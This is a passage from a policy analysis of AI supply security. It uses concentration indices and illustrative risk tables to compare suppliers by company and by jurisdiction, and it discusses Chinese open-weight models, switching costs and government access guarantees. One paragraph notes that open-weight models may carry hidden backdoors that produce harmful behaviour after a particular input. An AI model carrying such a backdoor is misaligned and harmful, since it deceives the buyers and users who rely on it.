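| Enriched uranium | A handful | Four to ten years for Urenco's American expansions | Easy for uranium, slow for some fuel assemblies | No, but Russia has about 40 percent of capacity |
| Heavy rare earths | Almost none outside China | Almost fifteen years for Japan's alternative | Hard in high-temperature magnets | China, for nearly all supply |

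The case for relying on diverse markets is strongest for oil and weakest for heavy rare earths. Uranium is in between, and reactor owners' large fuel stocks give them more time to find a new supplier than a factory has when its gas runs out.

Diversity can also cost public money, as Japan's support for Lynas and American funding for new enrichment plants show. In both markets, buyers who looked only at price would have stayed with the dominant supplier.

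### Five AI companies and one government

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is close to 0 when there are many small suppliers and 1 when there is only one. A buyer that divides its AI spending equally among five companies has an index of 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, which suggests a diverse supply. But if all five are American, the index calculated by jurisdiction is 1² = 1, because one government has jurisdiction over the whole supply.

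Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company has a 5 percent chance a year of failing its customers for reasons of its own, and each government has a 2 percent chance a year of ordering all its companies to stop serving the buyer. Suppose also that all these events are independent.

| Contracts | H by company | H by jurisdiction | Yearly chance of losing every supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.9% |
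| Two American | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.2% |
| Five American | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| One American, one from another country | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

If a buyer already has one American supplier, a contract with a second removes most of the risk of losing supply because a company fails. Three more American contracts add almost no protection, because the remaining risk is a government order that stops all five suppliers. The buyer is therefore safer with one American and one foreign supplier than with five American ones.

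The June 2026 order was narrower than the one in this example. It covered two models from one company, so a customer that also had a contract with OpenAI still had access to a frontier model. But the reasoning behind the order could have applied more widely. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the exploit behind the shutdown.

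A company's location does not always show which government can control it. Manus, an AI company, moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025. China still ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus in April 2026, according to Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East.

Having suppliers in two jurisdictions makes a buyer safer only if either supplier can work without the other, and some services need both. Alibaba has arranged for the American company Fireworks AI to host one of its Qwen models. Beijing could stop Alibaba from supplying the model, and Washington could stop Fireworks from running it. At the 2 percent rate given above, the chance of an order that interrupts this service is about 4 percent a year, twice that of a purely American service.

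### Open-weight and non-American models

A downloaded open-weight model is the hardest substitute for a government to take away. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one such model, V4, in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, found that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, according to ORF Middle East. Epoch AI's general estimate is four months, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the Center's covers only DeepSeek's model.

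Yadav argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, and that buyers then choose on price. V4 costs about a seventh as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models' share of weekly use rose from under 2 percent in October 2024 to over 45 percent in April 2026. This shows that many developers can switch, but OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, and a bank with one provider built into its systems would find it harder.

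The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, but thinks these models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Chinese models are therefore a weaker substitute for a European bank that needs to find flaws in its own software than for a company that wants to summarise documents.

Europe has its own suppliers, including the French company Mistral. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) doubts that Europe can pay for successive generations of frontier models, because it lacks cheap energy, a unified capital market and cloud companies as large as the American ones. European governments may still buy locally for their most sensitive work. In June 2026 France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it would replace the American company Palantir with the French company ChapsVision. Palantir's software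 is a data analysis tool, not a frontier model, but the decision shows that an agency will switch to a local product it finds acceptable.

Chicago Policy Review also warns that turning to China would give Europe a deeper dependence than its current one. The warning is more convincing for a service that runs on Chinese servers than for a downloaded model, because Beijing cannot withdraw a file that a European company already has. It could, however, stop Chinese developers from publishing the next version.

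Security is a more immediate concern. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights but not the training data or the full training method, so a buyer can't rule out a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular input. Running the model on isolated machines keeps data from leaking abroad but doesn't stop the model from writing unsafe code. Yadav also expects American agencies to look more closely at companies that use Chinese models on a large scale, as they did with users of Huawei's equipment. A company that adopted a Chinese model as protection against Washington might therefore attract American restrictions.

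### What switching takes

A free model still needs chips to run on, and a buyer without its own machines has to rent them, often from an American cloud company. If an American order cut off many countries at once, their companies would all compete for the same non-American capacity. Because data centres take long to build, this market would respond more slowly than the oil market did in 1990.

The buyer also has to adapt its software and check the new model's answers, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. A company that needed a month for this would have gained nothing by switching in June 2026, since the suspension ended after 18 days. A company could prepare by regularly sending a small part of its work to a second model. That costs money every month, but the company would learn which tasks the second model does badly before having to rely on it.

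### How guarantees and diversity affect each other

A reserve can keep a buyer going until other suppliers expand. Center on Global Energy Policy's *New Realities, New Risks* (2018) argues that emergency oil stocks can limit price spikes until the market adjusts. A shared AI reserve could similarly supply members while they arranged new contracts. In ordinary years, it could also pay for capacity from smaller suppliers, as Japan did with Lynas, so that an alternative still existed when members needed one.

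Alternative suppliers also make a supplier state's promise more believable, because a mistreated buyer can go elsewhere. Chicago Policy Review predicts that American leverage will last only as long as American models are clearly better and allies trust the terms of access. It proposes that Washington tell allies in advance when it may restrict their access and how it will protect them from abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies would report security incidents, check who uses the models and limit what they pass on. These conditions would not stop allies from also buying from other suppliers.

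A guarantee weakens diversity when it restricts purchases from other suppliers, as the UAE's deal for American chips restricted purchases from Chinese ones. Commercial terms can have a similar effect without a ban. For example, OpenAI gives larger discounts to customers that commit to spending more, which makes it expensive to keep a second provider.

A guarantee can also displace a second supplier, just as a public oil stock displaces private ones. In the earlier model, an unprotected importing country has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose a second supplier would prevent 60 percent of that loss and cost an extra $0.4 billion a year.

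| Protection | Expected yearly loss | Extra cost to the buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | None | $1.0 billion |
| Second supplier | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Free guarantee that works half the time | $0.5 billion | None | $0.5 billion |
| Both | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

With the guarantee, the country drops the second supplier it would otherwise pay for. This saves money, but the country's expected loss from a cut-off rises from $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion. The second supplier also loses a customer and may go out of business, leaving other buyers without that option.

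The sponsors of a guarantee could prevent this by covering only buyers that have a tested second provider, much as the IEA's sharing formula gives no extra oil to a member that let its stocks run down.
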